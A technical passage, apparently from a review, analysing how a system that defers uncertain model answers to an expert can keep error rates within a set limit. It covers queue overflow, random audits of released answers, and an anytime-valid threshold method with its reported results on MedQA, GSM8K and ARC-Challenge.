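On TruthfulQA at α = 0.10, deferring 62.1% of questions raised accuracy from 0.559 to 0.766. If one in five of the deferred questions timed out at random and the Primary answered them instead, accuracy would fall to about 0.725. That would be 10.8 points below the Guardian alone, which exceeds the 10-point limit.

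Lowering λ when the queue is long has a similar effect, but the operator can plan for it. Suppose the system applies a threshold calibrated for a 16% risk budget to the busiest quarter of questions and one calibrated for 8% to the rest. The average budget is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 8 = 10%. This average holds only if the busy-hour questions resemble the others, which they may not if an outbreak or a product recall caused the rush. The arrangement also gives people who ask at busy times twice the risk. Improvised changes are worse, because an operator who lowers λ whenever staff complain cannot state a risk budget.

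If the operator keeps the threshold fixed, there are three other ways to handle the overflow.

Waiting for an expert preserves the guarantee on the answers, though a correct reply about a drug interaction may be useless after the patient has taken the second drug. Waiting also fails when deferred questions keep arriving faster than the experts can review them.

Refusing is safer than releasing a doubtful answer if the user has another source of help, such as a pharmacy phone line. But a system can meet any limit on errors by refusing every question. Kotte and Khosravi and Huo both leave refusals out of the error rate, so an operator who relies on refusal should set a separate limit on how often the system refuses.

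A stronger model could also take the overflow, and its added risk is fairly easy to measure. The operator runs this reserve model in the background on deferred questions and compares its answers with the expert's, which the service is collecting anyway. With 400 comparisons and a disagreement rate of 15%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3.5 points. If 62.1% of questions are deferred, a fifth of those overflow, and the reserve disagrees with the expert on 15% of them, the added loss is

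0.621 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 1.9%

The operator could then calibrate the main threshold for 8% and stay within 10% overall. This is probably the best of the three options for routine questions. It is a poor choice where the law requires a named professional to decide, and the overflow has to wait in those cases.

### Auditing released answers

Suppose a manufacturer changes the strength of a common medicine, and a third of the Primary's released answers about doses are suddenly wrong. If the Primary stays as confident as before, the same kinds of questions still go to the pharmacist and the pharmacist's records look normal, so no rule that learns only from deferred questions can detect the change.

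Kotte proves a related result for the reverse situation. A system that learns only whether its released answers were right cannot guarantee a limit on their error rate under arbitrary change, unless it releases nothing. A monitor that was given the right answer to every question, including those whose answers it did not release, stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers, but someone has to supply all those right answers. On easier data, the monitor released 65–97% of answers.

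The affordable substitute is a random audit, in which an expert checks some released answers after the fact. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, the expert needs to check

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384 answers

At the earlier rate of $3.33 a review, this costs about $1,280. Since released answers are 38% of the total at α = 0.10, a 3-point error among them is an error of about 1.1 points in the loss over all questions.

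Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If the operator audits one released answer in ten, 1,000 questions yield about 38 audits, so reaching 384 audits requires more than 10,000 questions. A small service would need most of a year to receive that many. It would do better to audit every released answer for the first thousand questions or so and then audit less often.

Fewer audits are enough to catch a large change. About 70 give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. At an audit rate of one in ten, collecting that many takes roughly 1,800 questions, during which the service releases more than a hundred wrong answers. An operator in a dangerous field may want to audit more often, particularly after a change of model, staff or guidelines.

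The sample has to be random. User complaints can't replace it, because a patient who receives a plausible but wrong dose has no reason to complain. Audits that focus on low-confidence answers would miss the confident errors that the experts never see.

### A limit that holds at every moment

Khosravi and Huo aim for a stronger guarantee than any of those above. In their main example, a hospital uses a medical model that keeps learning from the hospital's own cases, under a contract that allows errors in at most 5% of released answers. They want this limit to hold at every moment on that hospital's own stream of questions. A guarantee that holds only on average over many hospitals, or only after a year, would be no use here.

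The method keeps a running total for each candidate threshold. The total starts at 1 and changes only when the threshold would release the answer to a question. With a 10% limit, a right answer might multiply the total by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the service runs. A total that reaches 20 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, and the system may start using that threshold. With several candidates, each total has to reach a higher number than 20, and the system uses the loosest threshold that has passed.

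With these multipliers, a threshold that makes no errors passes after 62 released answers, and one with a 5% error rate needs about 180. A threshold with a 7.5% error rate needs about 800 even with the best multipliers, because halving the gap between the error rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of answers required.

The table compares this method with what Khosravi and Huo call Conformal Arbitrage. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

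| Test and error limit | Error rate if the model answers everything | "Conformal Arbitrage" | Khosravi and Huo's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 20% | 31.5% | Released 28.4%, of which 8.0% wrong | Released 39.4%, of which 11.4% wrong |
| GSM8K, 5% | 5.0% | Released 9.0%, of which 0.3% wrong | Released 71.7%, of which 2.6% wrong |
| ARC-Challenge, 10% | 10.0% | Released nothing | Released 56.2%, of which 7.8% wrong |

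Khosravi and Huo compare their method with a version of Conformal Arbitrage that differs from the one Overman and Bayati proposed. They say their version sets its threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound, a cautious upper limit on an error rate. The original instead uses conformal risk control, which has no such bound and limits the loss over all questions rather than the error rate among released answers. With a 20% budget and a perfect expert, the original could in principle release up to 88.5% of the MedQA answers, of which about 23% would be wrong, and almost all of the GSM8K answers. The figures in the table also match those reported for ConfFact, another method in the same study, on all three tests. They show that a cautious fixed threshold can withhold many correct answers, but they are weak evidence about Conformal Arbitrage itself.

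The limit proven for every moment is α plus an allowance that shrinks as the system releases more answers, and the theorem does not specify the constants in that allowance. On one stream of competition maths problems with α set to 40%, the running error rate reached 57.7% in at least one run, but Khosravi and Huo counted no violation because this was within the allowance. They also started checking for violations only after the first 500 released answers, although they argue that an early cluster of failures would breach the hospital's contract. On MedQA, starting after 100 answers made no difference.

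The main streams repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, which gave the method more evidence about them than a real service would have. The proof also assumes that a threshold stays safe once it has passed. If conditions may worsen, the operator must periodically cancel all the passes and start again, which takes about 100–400 questions each time. In the rearranged streams, the method never exceeded its limit, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 set-ups.

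For an expert Guardian, the main difficulty is feedback. The standard version checks the model's answer to every question, whether or not the system releases it. An automatic checker can do this in a fraction of a second, but an expert who had to do it would save little time by having a model. Khosravi and Huo therefore offer a version that checks a random fraction of answers and gives each check more weight, and they name human review as one use for it. They tested it on maths problems with a 40% limit, in 20 runs of 2,000 questions:

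| Share of answers checked | Questions before the first threshold passed | Answers released | Runs counted as violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 1 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 3 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 6 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 6 |

The average error rate stayed below 31% in every row, but six violations in 20 runs is a lot for a method meant to avoid them.

An expert Guardian might do better than the last row suggests. Until a threshold passes, the system releases nothing, so the expert answers every question and the operator gets full feedback without extra checks. On these problems, the first threshold would pass after about 70 questions rather than 705. After that, the expert would still answer every deferred question, and only the released answers would need a random audit. Weighting each audited answer by the inverse of its chance of selection should keep the running totals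 valid. The published proof does not quite cover this arrangement, because it assumes the chance of a check is set before the question arrives, and here that chance depends on whether the Primary defers.
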